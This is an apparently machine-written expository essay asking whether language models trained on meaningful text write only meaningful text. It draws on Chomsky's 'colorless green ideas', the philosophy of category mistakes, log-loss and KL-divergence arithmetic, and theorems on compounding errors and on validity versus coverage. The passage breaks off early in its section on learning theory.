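# Does training on meaningful sentences yield a model that writes only meaningful sentences?

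## The claim, the counter-argument and what counts as meaningful

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. It then generates new text by picking one word after another. Most of what people write makes sense. Does a model trained on sensible writing therefore produce only sensible writing? If it produces some nonsense, is the training method the cause, or is it something else?

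The dispute became concrete with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a network with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, trained only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. Its output could stay coherent for a page or more, but it sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason or described fires burning under water. Even on subjects that the training data covered heavily, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus, only about half of the samples were reasonable.

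Douglas Summers-Stay, in *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued against people who called the model "just huge statistics". He used the full-size GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019 according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-2*, and had it complete a sentence defining "decapitated". He got back mostly talk of cutting and killing, one mention of a head, and one suggestion that the word means falling from a great height. That is roughly right, and Summers-Stay thought such results enough to credit GPT-2 with an "abstract understanding", the sort a person gets from reading about a war they did not fight in. But he also reported, from a published test of common sense, that GPT-2 tends to give a sentence and its opposite about the same probability. His explanation was that GPT-2 "has only ever seen sentences that make sense" and, never having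 met the other kind, "makes no effort to avoid them". (The remedy he pointed to was unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for unwanted text.)

Stephen Wolfram (2023), creator of the Wolfram Language, started from the same premise but reached a different conclusion. Writing about ChatGPT, OpenAI's later chatbot, he observed that "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish" is grammatical but basically meaningless, and that nobody would count it a success if ChatGPT wrote it. There is no general theory of which sentences are meaningful, but he proposed that ChatGPT had implicitly "developed a theory for" this after training on billions of "(presumably meaningful)" sentences.

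Summers-Stay infers that a model trained only on meaningful sentences can't tell what to avoid, while Wolfram infers that it has learned to avoid nonsense. Wolfram bases his case on a comparison with grammar. Nobody programs the rules of English syntax into ChatGPT, yet it follows them well, and he suspects that meaningful language has fairly simple rules that a network can learn in the same way. This comparison weakens Summers-Stay's explanation, at least in its simplest form. Web pages don't contain much word salad either, so GPT-2 had no more chance to learn to avoid bad grammar than to avoid nonsense, yet its paragraphs still read like English. A shortage of bad examples evidently isn't enough by itself to make bad output common. However, Wolfram only strongly suspects that sense works like grammar and doesn't demonstrate it, and sense may be much harder to learn from patterns of words.

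"Effort", of course, is a figure of speech. The checkable claim underneath it is that nothing in the training procedure penalises nonsense as such.

### From prediction to writing

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the fragment "So long and thanks for". Given those words, their example model puts a probability of 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". During training the right answer is already there in the text. Suppose it is "all". The model then incurs a penalty, the log loss:

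loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that occurred)

With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next token had been "that", the loss would have been −log 0.08, or about 2.53. If the model had given the right token a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. Training repeats this calculation over the whole body of text and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. No human needs to grade the predictions, because the correct token is the one that comes next in the text.

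Summers-Stay is right that the formula has no term for whether a continuation makes sense. But it is less obvious how much this matters, since a penalty can discourage something even if the formula has no term for it.

To write text, a program draws one token at random according to the same model's probabilities (so "all" comes up 44% of the time), adds it to the text, and has the model compute new probabilities for the next token. After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of any text the model could write, including the electrons sentence, is likewise the product of its tokens' probabilities.

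Full sampling draws from the model's unaltered probabilities, but in practice people often alter them first. The usual way is to change a setting called temperature. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) explain that a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0 always selects the most likely token, and values above 1 flatten the probabilities towards pure randomness. The slides put ChatGPT's web interface at 0.7. Another common method is truncation, which removes low-probability tokens before each draw. Summers-Stay kept only the ten most likely tokens. OpenAI also used truncation for the samples in its announcement, and its staff then chose among the results by hand. Much of the GPT-2 text that people were arguing about had therefore already been filtered, which can hide nonsense to which the model gave some probability.

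GPT-2 was a base model, trained only to predict the next token. The chatbots that most people know have also been through post-training, which uses other material and has other goals. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers train a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Wolfram describes another step, in which people rate the model's output, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and developers use that network to tune the original model. He says that text from a model that has had only raw training often seems reasonable but tends, in longer pieces, to "wander off" in ways that human readers easily notice.

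### Three ways of not making sense

The electrons sentence fails because its parts don't fit together: electrons don't eat and theories have no colour. Philosophers call this a category mistake.

A commenter under the LessWrong post had noticed one kind of sentence so often that they named it the "GPT swerve". In the example, the writers say they support recycling, give as their reason that it doesn't actually improve the environment, and conclude that this is why they are against it. People can support or oppose recycling, and each clause would make sense elsewhere, but the clauses don't fit together. A text can therefore be free of category mistakes and still be incoherent with its own context. OpenAI's "unnatural topic switching" is the same fault on a larger scale.

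"Polar bears are found in the tropics" is false but meaningful, because a sentence must mean something to be false. When people ask whether a model trained on meaningful sentences writes only meaningful sentences, the relevant faults are category mistakes and incoherence, and this sentence has neither. Research on why models produce falsehoods bears on the question only where its reasoning would hold equally well if "false" were replaced with "nonsensical".

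The LessWrong post switches between these readings, which weakens its argument. The common-sense test pairs sentences, for example one saying that people need their air conditioner on a hot day and one saying that they don't. The second is false, but anyone can understand it. If GPT-2 gives the two similar probabilities, that shows it is poor at telling true or plausible sentences from others, but very little about whether it would write meaningless sentences, such as one about electrons eating theories. Summers-Stay's remarks on polar bears also concern truth rather than meaningfulness. He found that the true sentence about the Arctic was more probable than its negation, and attributed this to "not found" being a rarer phrase than "found".

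Some cases are borderline. A fire under water isn't obviously a category mistake, since a fire is the kind of thing that can have a location. It would be false in a news report, might be fine in a fairy tale, and would clash with the rest of an otherwise realistic story. Wolfram makes a similar point with an elephant that travels to the Moon. This hasn't happened, but it breaks no rule about what sort of thing can do what, and a work of fiction could include it.

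### Colorless green ideas

The textbook example of a category mistake comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). The linguistics blog Language Log reproduces the passage in its post *Furious sleeping continues*. Chomsky set "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" beside the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". The two are equally nonsensical, he wrote, but any speaker of English will recognise that only the first is grammatical. So a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful. *Colorless green ideas and the others* (Konvička, 2022) traces this observation back to medieval grammarians such as Thomas of Erfurt, who around 1300 judged "categorical cape" grammatical but deviant in meaning. Bertrand Russell gave the example "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" in 1940.

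Chomsky also concluded that any statistical model would have to rule out both word sequences as equally "remote" from English, since presumably neither had ever turned up in English discourse. According to Language Log, researchers refuted this in the late 1990s with old-fashioned statistical methods, because a model that works with slightly more abstract patterns than exact word sequences can tell the two apart without having seen either. The refutation also counts against the idea that training on meaningful sentences excludes nonsense. A model that rates an unseen sentence as good English because its adjectives come before its nouns will rate grammatical nonsense above word salad. Models can write new meaningful sentences only because they generalise beyond what they have seen, and the same generalising gives some probability to grammatical nonsense.

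The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes a long-running disagreement over whether category mistakes are meaningless. Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term, held that they are, and so many philosophers agreed that in 1954 Arthur Prior complained that anyone who thought them merely false now counted as a heretic. Prior thought them merely false, as did W. V. Quine, who described the orthodox view as a "spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Chomsky changed his position in 1965 and called such sentences ungrammatical. One problem with that view is that Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, so syntax would need a rule about grapes to explain why it is wrong to use the verb for picking dates.

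The case for meaninglessness is mainly that these sentences strike people as making no sense at all, and "grammatical but meaningless" would also be a tidy definition of them. The case against it is more varied. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is unremarkable if the speaker is thinking about a pen and very odd if it is the number two. But what a sentence means in English shouldn't depend on what the speaker has in mind, so it seems to have a meaning both times. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" is an acceptable report of a dream, and it is hard to see how it could be if "her toothbrush is pregnant" meant nothing. A critic may also call a poem pregnant, and on one leading account of metaphor, hearers use the literal meaning to work out the figurative one, so the sentence must have a literal meaning. Other philosophers take positions in between, on which a category mistake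 has a meaning but expresses no proposition, or expresses one that is neither true nor false.

If the heretics are right, category mistakes are a kind of falsehood, and nonsense is harder to distinguish from error. This matters less than it might seem for judging what a model writes. The encyclopedia entry finds no satisfactory definition of a category mistake and instead describes it by example, as a sentence that is odd in the way "The number two is blue" is odd. Readers can apply that test whichever theory explains the oddness.

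The dependence on context still carries over. "The tree forgave the boy" is a category mistake in a forestry manual but an ordinary line in a children's story, so meaningfulness has to be judged for whole texts rather than individual sentences. The meaningful set is the set of all texts that count as meaningful under whichever reading of the word is in use. A model's nonsense rate is the probability that a text sampled from it falls outside that set.

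Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a different thesis, which would make the nonsense rate 100 per cent for every model. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if somebody intends something by them. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sporting equipment depends on what the speaker meant, and on their view a language model can't have meant either. Opponents, including Cappelen and Dever, reply that a model can refer to things by deferring to the linguistic community, as people do when they use the name "Aristotle" without having met him. Even if the thesis is right, it can't separate good output from bad, because it makes a correct sentence about polar bears as meaningless as the sentence about electrons. Hattangadi and Schoubye themselves grant that the outputs are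 fluent and informative, and that readers can gain knowledge from them. Their argument leaves open whether a model writes the kind of text that would make sense coming from a person.

### Text that people really write

The premise that GPT-2 was trained only on sensible sentences is false. OpenAI collected its training pages by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, the site's approval points. OpenAI took this as a sign that other people had found a page interesting, "whether educational or funny". The threshold probably kept out much junk, but funny pages are likely to contain some nonsense. Bigger collections come from automatic crawls of the web. Wollowski (2025), in *Large Language Models*, lists filters used for one of them, a 156-billion-token corpus called C4. These filters remove duplicates, code and sentences with offensive words,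 but none checks whether a sentence makes sense.

Training text therefore includes nonsense, some of it deliberate and rather good. Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" is on the web. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has been copied so often that, as Language Log remarks, anyone wanting to test a current model would have to make up a new sentence. The poet John Hollander ended a poem with it, after a line about the slumber of crimson thoughts, and there it more or less makes sense. Training text also contradicts itself. Pages from different years named Barack Obama or Donald Trump as the current president, and Summers-Stay found that GPT-2 named either one depending on the prompt.

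A model that perfectly predicted a corpus like this would write some nonsense too, because it would be imitating the corpus faithfully. The more interesting question is whether a model would still write nonsense if every training text made sense. Answering it requires training material in which every item is known to be valid, and nobody can check that for the open web.

### How much is the claim claiming?

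Someone who says that these models write sense may mean only that they rarely write nonsense. How rarely depends on the model and the year. OpenAI's figure of about 50 per cent is a rough estimate for one model in 2019, and OpenAI did not define "reasonable". The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a critic, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists trivial tasks that a new model fails, and a bigger model handles them a few months or years later. The fact that GPT-2 wrote about fires underwater is not evidence of how often its successors write nonsense.

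The claim that a model writes only meaningful sentences is far stronger. It requires a nonsense rate of exactly zero, so a single meaningless sentence sampled from the model refutes it. Wolfram himself reports something close to a counterexample. He trained a small network only on balanced sequences of opening and closing brackets, and after about 10 million examples learning seemed to have converged. Given a sequence in which every bracket already had its partner, the network still put a 15 per cent probability on another closing bracket, which would unbalance the sequence. Wolfram attributes this to the network's shallowness, and thinks English is more forgiving because nearby words give so many hints. He may well be right, but that is only a reason to expect fewer errors, and the claim requires that there be none.

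The causal claim is separate from both, and it is the one Summers-Stay and Wolfram disagree about. Wolfram attributes sensible output to training on sensible text, while Summers-Stay attributes failures to the training objective. Neither has quite the right evidence. ChatGPT was trained with human feedback as well as prediction, so its sensible output may be partly due to the people who rated its answers. GPT-2 was trained without human feedback, but its lapses could come from its size, the web pages it learned from, or too little training, and a different objective might not have prevented any of them. Showing that the objective is responsible would require comparing two models that share their data and design and differ only in what the training penalises.

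## What the training loss does to the probability of nonsense

A model's probabilities for the next token must sum to one, so when training raises the probability of one token, it lowers the probability of others. Training on meaningful sentences therefore lowers the probability of nonsense, even though log loss doesn't measure whether a text makes sense and the training data doesn't label nonsense. The size of the reduction depends on how well the model can fit the text and on how long the texts are.

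### Pushing down whatever didn't occur

For each token in its vocabulary, a network computes a score, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

Here exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. Substituting the softmax into the log loss and differentiating gives a simple result:

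gradient for the token that occurred = its probability − 1

gradient for any other token = its probability

A positive gradient means a higher score would raise the loss, so training lowers the score. If "all" follows the textbook fragment "So long and thanks for", its gradient is 0.44 − 1, or −0.56, and its score goes up. The gradients for "the", "your" and "that" are 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, and their scores go down. The score of "gravel" also goes down, though its probability was too small to show in the rounded figures.

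"The" is a good continuation, yet this step lowers its score much more than it lowers the score of "gravel". The score recovers because other texts do continue with "the", and training on those texts raises it. The gradient for a token's score, averaged over all the times the fragment appears, is the model's probability for the token minus the proportion of times it came next. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, point out that this difference also measures how well the token's frequency distinguishes the model's writing from real text. If "the" is more common in real text than in the model's output, training raises its score. If a token never follows a certain opening, every training step on that opening lowers its score.

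Every sensible sentence in training therefore counts slightly against all the alternatives to it, which is the discouragement that Summers-Stay thought was missing.

The push weakens as the token's probability falls, because its size equals that probability. In the simplest case, where training can move every score freely, each halving of the probability of a token that never occurs takes about twice as long as the last, and the probability never reaches zero. Training can't move each score freely in a real network, because the same parameters produce the scores in every context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of a model learning that "home" can appear where "house" has appeared. Sharing parameters lets a network give nonsense a low probability in contexts it has never seen, but it can also spread probability to combinations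 that make no sense.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that if a detector can distinguish a model's output from the training texts, a model with lower training loss exists. The detector gives each text a number between 0 and 1, higher for texts that look as if the model wrote them. Its advantage, a, is its average on the model's output minus its average on the training texts. If a is positive, scaling down the probability of each text according to the detector's number can lower the training loss by at least a²/2. A perfect nonsense detector would return 1 for nonsense and 0 for sensible text, so if all the training texts are sensible, its advantage equals the rate at which the model writes nonsense. A model that writes detectable nonsense therefore has a higher loss than a better model would. If a neural network can detect the nonsense, a somewhat larger network can combine the detector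 with the original model. The theorem shows that this better model exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### How much nonsense a given loss allows

Even a perfect model has some loss, because people aren't perfectly predictable. A model's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest average that any model could achieve. It equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the text distribution to the model, which is never negative and is measured in nats when the loss uses natural logarithms.

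Suppose that everything people write is meaningful, and that a model writes nonsense with probability r. Now repair the model by hand. Set the probability of every meaningless text to zero and divide all the other probabilities by 1 − r, so that they add up to 1 again. Every text that people write has become more probable by the same factor, so the loss on each falls by −log(1 − r). The repaired model's excess loss can't be below zero, which means that the original model's was at least −log(1 − r). Rearranging gives a ceiling:

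nonsense rate ≤ 1 − exp(−excess loss of the whole text)

The excess loss here is the total over all the tokens of a text, so the ceiling rises with length. If the excess is 0.01 nats per token, the figures are:

| Tokens in the text | Total excess loss (nats) | Nonsense rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

This is a real but weak guarantee for a sentence of 20 tokens, and it is useless for a page of 500. Guaranteeing less than 1 per cent nonsense at that length would require an excess loss of no more than about 0.00002 nats per token. We also can't calculate the ceiling for an actual model, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on English, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that a finite sample doesn't determine the KL divergence exactly. The excess must also be an average over everything people might write, so a low loss on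 memorised training texts doesn't count.

If 1 per cent of a perfect model's sentences are replaced with gibberish, every real sentence has 99 per cent of its former probability, and the loss rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per sentence. At 20 tokens a sentence, that is 0.0005 nats per token. By comparison, the loss on one fairly well-predicted token in the textbook example was 0.82. Training therefore discourages nonsense only weakly, and a network of limited size may lower its loss more by improving something else.

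Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, mix a good model of images with a bad one, such as white noise, so that 99 per cent of the samples come from the bad one. This raises the loss by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats per image, while the losses of different models on small photographs of 32 by 32 pixels can differ by thousands of nats. The same reasoning applies to text. Spread over 500 tokens, 4.61 nats is about 0.009 nats per token. A model with an excess loss below 0.01 nats per token could therefore write nonsense 99 per cent of the time, so the 99.3 per cent in the table isn't just the result of a careless derivation.

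Each text the mixture generates is either sensible throughout or noise throughout. It still predicts human writing well because the first few words of a text show which component of the mixture fits. If the good component gives the first ten tokens a million times the probability that the noise does, the odds go from 99 to 1 against the good component to about 10,000 to 1 in its favour. From then on, the mixture predicts almost as well as the good model alone. Every training text starts sensibly, so the fault raises the training loss only on those first few tokens. When the mixture generates a text from scratch, it has no earlier words to shift the odds, so it produces noise 99 times in 100.

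Nobody builds a language model like this on purpose. Theis and colleagues also mention an experiment in which models with better likelihoods produced samples that people found more convincing, though it used only small patches of images. Their example shows that a good likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples, but it gives no reason to think that trained networks usually fail this way.

A model can also write sensibly without having a low loss. Theis and colleagues consider a lookup table that stores training images and reproduces them. A program that stored and reproduced training texts would write as sensibly as those texts, but it would give every new text a probability of zero, so its loss on new text would be infinite.

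### Arguments and lorries

A corpus small enough to work through by hand shows where nonsense can come from when all the training text makes sense. Suppose people write only two sentences, equally often:

- Arguments carry weight.
- Lorries carry gravel.

Suppose too that the model predicts each word only from the previous word. Half the sentences in the corpus start with "Arguments" and half with "Lorries", and the next word is always "carry". After "carry" comes "weight" half the time and "gravel" half the time. Such a model gets the lowest loss by matching these proportions, which gives four sentences a probability of 1/4 each. Two of them are in the corpus. Of the two new ones, "Lorries carry weight" makes sense and "Arguments carry gravel" is nonsense.

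More training wouldn't help, because the gradient is already zero. Each occurrence of "Arguments carry weight" lowers the probability of "gravel" after "carry", each occurrence of "Lorries carry gravel" raises it by the same amount, and the model can't treat the two cases differently.

The lowest achievable loss here is log 2, or 0.69 nats per sentence, since nobody can predict which of the two sentences will come. The model's loss is log 4, or 1.39 nats, so its excess loss is 0.69 nats. This limits the probability of nonsense to at most 50 per cent. The actual probability is 25 per cent, because half of the misplaced probability went to a new sentence that makes sense. Neither the loss nor the formula for the ceiling distinguishes new sentences that make sense from those that don't.

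Some models of this kind avoid the nonsense, but log loss penalises them heavily. To give "Arguments carry gravel" a probability of zero, a model must either never start with "Arguments" or never put "gravel" after "carry". Either way, it gives one of the two training sentences a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite. Getting close to zero also raises the loss. If "weight" follows "carry" 99 per cent of the time, the nonsense rate falls fiftyfold, from 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the loss more than doubles, from 1.39 to 3.00 nats.

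A model that uses the whole sentence so far avoids this problem. After "Arguments carry" it gives "weight" a probability of 1, and after "Lorries carry" it gives "gravel" a probability of 1. Its excess loss is zero and it writes no nonsense, but it can no longer write "Lorries carry weight". An ideal model would write the three sensible sentences and not the fourth, "Arguments carry gravel". If it gave each of the three a probability of 1/3, its loss on this corpus would be log 3, an excess of 0.41 nats, which is worse than that of the model that can only repeat what it has read. Nothing in the two sentences indicates that lorries can carry weight while arguments can't carry gravel. A larger corpus might well do so, through sentences about vans, bridges and evidence. But low loss on the corpus can't distinguish sensible new sentences from nonsense, because the corpus contains neither. Hanneke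 and colleagues have proved theorems about this conflict between validity and coverage.

### Two directions of divergence

Log loss can penalize a model without limit for leaving out a text that people write. The penalty for adding a text that people never write is limited to the effect of the probability it takes away from other texts. This asymmetry comes from the direction of the KL divergence, KL(p‖q), where p is the probability with which people produce a text and q is the probability the model gives it.

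forward KL = average of log(p/q) over the texts that people write

reverse KL = average of log(q/p) over the texts that the model writes

Training on log loss minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages log(p/q) over the texts people write, where p is a text's probability in human writing and q is its probability under the model. log(p/q) is very large when the model gives almost no probability to something people do write. A text that people never write isn't included in the average, so it matters only through the probability it takes from other texts. The reverse KL divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to a text people never write, but it rises only a little if the model leaves out half of what people write.

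In the corpus of arguments and lorries, the model that uses only the previous word has a forward KL of 0.69 nats and an infinite reverse KL. Minimising the reverse KL instead would give a model that writes no nonsense but always writes the same sentence, either "Arguments carry weight" or "Lorries carry gravel". Its reverse KL would be 0.69 nats and its forward KL would be infinite.

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that reverse KL is the ideal objective for producing natural-looking output. A person judging a sample asks how likely somebody would be to write it, which depends on p rather than q. Forward KL, he wrote, produces models that "overgeneralise". But he didn't think anyone could simply switch to reverse KL. Calculating it requires the value of p for texts the model has invented, and a corpus supplies only examples of what people wrote. If the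 corpus itself is taken as p, every text outside it has a probability of zero, including sensible ones.

Both versions are at their minimum when the model matches the text distribution exactly, so the direction matters only when the match is imperfect. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with human ages. Suppose a model must treat every age from 0 to some maximum as equally likely. The oldest living person was 119 when they wrote, so any maximum below 119 gives that person a probability of zero and makes the loss infinite. The best fit therefore has a maximum of 119, and about 17 per cent of the people it generates are over 100. They attribute this to an inflexible model family. With a more flexible family, the model that best predicts the data is also the one whose output is hardest to distinguish from the data. Letting the lorry model use the whole sentence also makes it more flexible.

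Even in a flexible model, the training loss still favours leaving some probability on unlikely words. According to Hewitt and colleagues, a language model can reach a low loss on new text either by identifying exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is very difficult, or by leaving a little probability on every word. Setting aside 0.1 per cent of the probability for unlikely tokens adds only 0.001 nats per token to the loss. If the model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the token then occurs, the loss on that token is 20.7 nats, as much as the set-aside probability adds over some 20,000 tokens. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the usual practice of training on each text only once encourages models to spread probability in this way, because every training step then uses text that is new to the model. They describe a language model as a mixture of the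 true distribution and a nearly uniform one. They call this an idealised assumption, but it fits well with what the loss rewards.

### No token gets zero

The strongest form of the claim, that the model can write only meaningful sentences, is false for any model with a softmax under full sampling. Since exp(x) is greater than zero for every x, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is also above zero. The model can therefore write any sequence of tokens, including Wolfram's sentence about electrons, whatever it was trained on.

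This refutation is easy, though, and has little bearing on what anyone will see. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that if every score lies between −B and B and the vocabulary has V tokens, a softmax gives no token a probability below 1/(V × exp(2B)). With 50,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ten tokens in a row at this minimum would have a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁴, and nobody will ever sample them. A computer may even round a small enough probability down to zero, but rounding depends only on size, so it can remove a rare but sensible word as well as an absurd one.

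The sum of many tiny probabilities is a more practical concern. If 50,000 out-of-place tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, the chance of drawing one of them is 0.5 per cent at every step, and this risk accumulates over a text of several hundred tokens. People usually apply truncation before sampling for this reason.

### Do errors multiply?

A well-known argument holds that those chances must eventually ruin any long text. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, and mistakes are independent, then a text of n tokens contains no mistake with probability

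(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per token, 61 per cent of 500-token texts are correct, but only 0.7 per cent of 5,000-token texts are. Rohatgi and colleagues name the computer scientist Yann LeCun among those who have suggested that compounding errors fundamentally limit models that write one token at a time.

The arithmetic is correct, and the formula holds even without strict independence if e is the chance of a mistake at each position, given that everything before it was right, and that chance is the same at every position. But there is little reason to expect the chance to be constant. In "Arguments carry gravel" all the risk falls on the last word, since "carry" was never in doubt. Mistakes may also cluster. If 1 per cent of a model's texts are gibberish from start to finish and the rest are flawless, its average error rate per token is 1 per cent. The formula then predicts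 that under 0.7 per cent of 500-token texts will be correct, although 99 per cent are.

The argument also assumes that a wrong token stays wrong. Later words can often fix it, because whether a token makes sense depends on the whole text. "Her toothbrush is pregnant" is acceptable if the next few words make clear that it describes a dream. The incoherent kind of nonsense is harder to repair, since a later clause would have to explain away a contradiction without creating another.

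But one mistake can make the next more likely. In training, the network always continues text that a person wrote, while in generation it continues its own. Huszár writes that after an unlikely beginning, the recurrent networks of the time "typically" had "a hard time recovering" and went on to produce what looks like a random string. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting how often such sequences occurred in its training text. They smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution, so that no word had zero probability. One sample begins as a fairly plausible medical description, until the model picks a word that never followed the previous four in the training text. The resulting sequence isn't in the counts either, so the next word is drawn from the uniform distribution alone, and the text turns into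 a string of unrelated fragments. Neural networks generalise much better than this, and how far their long samples drift is an empirical question. Such a collapse makes the texts that contain mistakes worse, but it doesn't change the share that are free of mistakes, which is all that (1 − e)ⁿ measures.

With an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token text has a total excess of 0.5 nats, and the ceiling on the probability of nonsense is 39 per cent. The compounding formula gives the same figure when e is 0.1 per cent. So the compounding argument gives roughly the highest probability of nonsense that the loss permits, if the excess per token stays the same as texts get longer. Whether it does depends on whether the model can fit the text.

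### When the model can fit the text, and when it can't

Suppose each text in the lorry corpus now consists of ten sentences, each chosen at random from the original two. The model that uses only the previous word writes a sensible sentence with probability 0.75, so its chance of writing ten in a row is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. The compounding argument is right for this model. The model that uses the whole sentence writes only sensible sentences, however many the text contains.

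Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version of the good case. Their subject is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to act by imitating recorded examples, and next-token prediction is a special case of it. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which one calculates by taking (√p − √q)² for every possible text and adding up the results. Suppose that one of the candidate models matches the text distribution exactly, and that training picks the candidate with the lowest log loss on N texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

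squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 × log(number of candidates / δ) / N

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts. If people never write a certain text, p is zero and the text adds its full probability q to the squared Hellinger distance, so the nonsense rate can't exceed that distance. With a million candidates, 100,000 training texts and δ set at 1 per cent, the nonsense rate is at most 0.04 per cent, whether the texts have 20 tokens or 20,000. The per-token error rate must therefore shrink as texts get longer, which is possible because longer training texts also provide more evidence about each token.

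So errors don't have to compound. But the guarantee requires strong conditions, and for real networks it gives no useful limit if one simply counts the candidates. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, so at 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 17 billion. Dividing twice that by 8 million web pages gives a limit of around 4,000 on a quantity that can't exceed 2. Theorists have subtler ways to measure the size of a model class, which may give a tighter limit. The requirement that one of the candidates match human writing exactly is harder to avoid.

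Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when none does, using the same measure of error. They show that the error of the model that training picks can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. They also show that the growth is essentially no faster than this if no candidate underestimates the probability of any token by more than a fixed factor.

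Their example of how it can happen needs only two candidate models, and numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose texts are 500 tokens long and use only the tokens "a" and "b". One prompt in a thousand is of a rare type, and the correct response to it is 500 b's. The correct response to all other prompts is 500 a's. Model A is perfect except on the rare prompts, where each token is equally likely to be "a" or "b". Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but it gets the first token wrong one time in five on a different type of prompt, which makes up about 35 per cent of all prompts.

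Model A produces a wrong text 0.1 per cent of the time and model B about 7 per cent of the time, yet B has the lower log loss. On a rare prompt, A gives each of the 500 correct tokens a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 347 nats, or 0.35 averaged over all prompts. B's mistake affects a single token, where it gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent, for a loss of only 0.22 nats, or 0.08 averaged over all prompts. Log loss counts every token of a rare text that A can't predict, so A's loss rises with the text's length. Total variation distance, another possible training measure, counts each failure once, as would a reader who only wants to know whether a text is right. More data wouldn't give A the lower log loss, because B's true loss is lower.

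A better method could avoid this in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a procedure that compares candidate models in pairs by the probabilities they give to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can count. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best available, however long the texts are, but the procedure is impractical for large model classes. Changing the loss while still fitting the model one token position at a time doesn't remove the problem. They prove that for any such method, the factor grows at least in proportion to text length in some cases.

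They acknowledge a weakness in that proof. In the cases it constructs, the best model's error is 2⁻ᴴ for texts of H tokens, or about 10⁻¹⁵¹ for 500 tokens, so multiplying it by 500 makes no practical difference. Their last major result concerns simplified models in which training adjusts only the final layer of scores. If a standard assumption from cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm for these models can reduce the growth to much less than some power of the length. This does not rule out growth slower than direct proportion, and for texts with a two-token vocabulary they give an algorithm that divides the factor by any chosen constant but needs more computing time.

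These are worst-case results, and they don't establish which case a large language model is in. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that a model of limited capacity may be unable to represent all the text on the internet, which would put it in the bad case. But they also doubt that their measure of misfit is meaningful for language models. A factor of 500 matters if the best available model is wrong about one text in ten thousand, because it raises the limit to 5 per cent. If the best model already differs substantially from human writing, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, and the theory puts no limit on how much nonsense the trained model writes.

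## Theorems on learning to produce only valid text from valid examples

A program can avoid writing nonsense by repeating its training examples, such as "Arguments carry weight" and "Lorries carry gravel". It is much harder to write new sentences that all make sense when the program has only meaningful examples to learn from and no labelled nonsense. Learning theorists have studied what any learning method, not just next-token training, can achieve under those conditions. Some of their theorems show that a good imitator of text must make certain errors, while another shows that a learner can eventually stop making errors altogether. These results are compatible because a learner that only has to write something valid has an easier task than one that has to write everything people write.

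### Validity and coverage as separate aims

*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) attributes nonsense to "model error", meaning that no model in the available class matches human writing exactly. Its simplest example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. For decades, such models gave real text a much higher likelihood than grammars based on linguistic theory did, but one trained on the Wall Street Journal produced "rates of interest stores as Mexico and gram Brazil on market conditions".

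They therefore judge a model by two measures. Coverage depends on how much probability the model gives to texts that people write, and validity is the probability that a text sampled from the model is valid. If "valid" means "meaningful", validity is 1 minus the nonsense rate.

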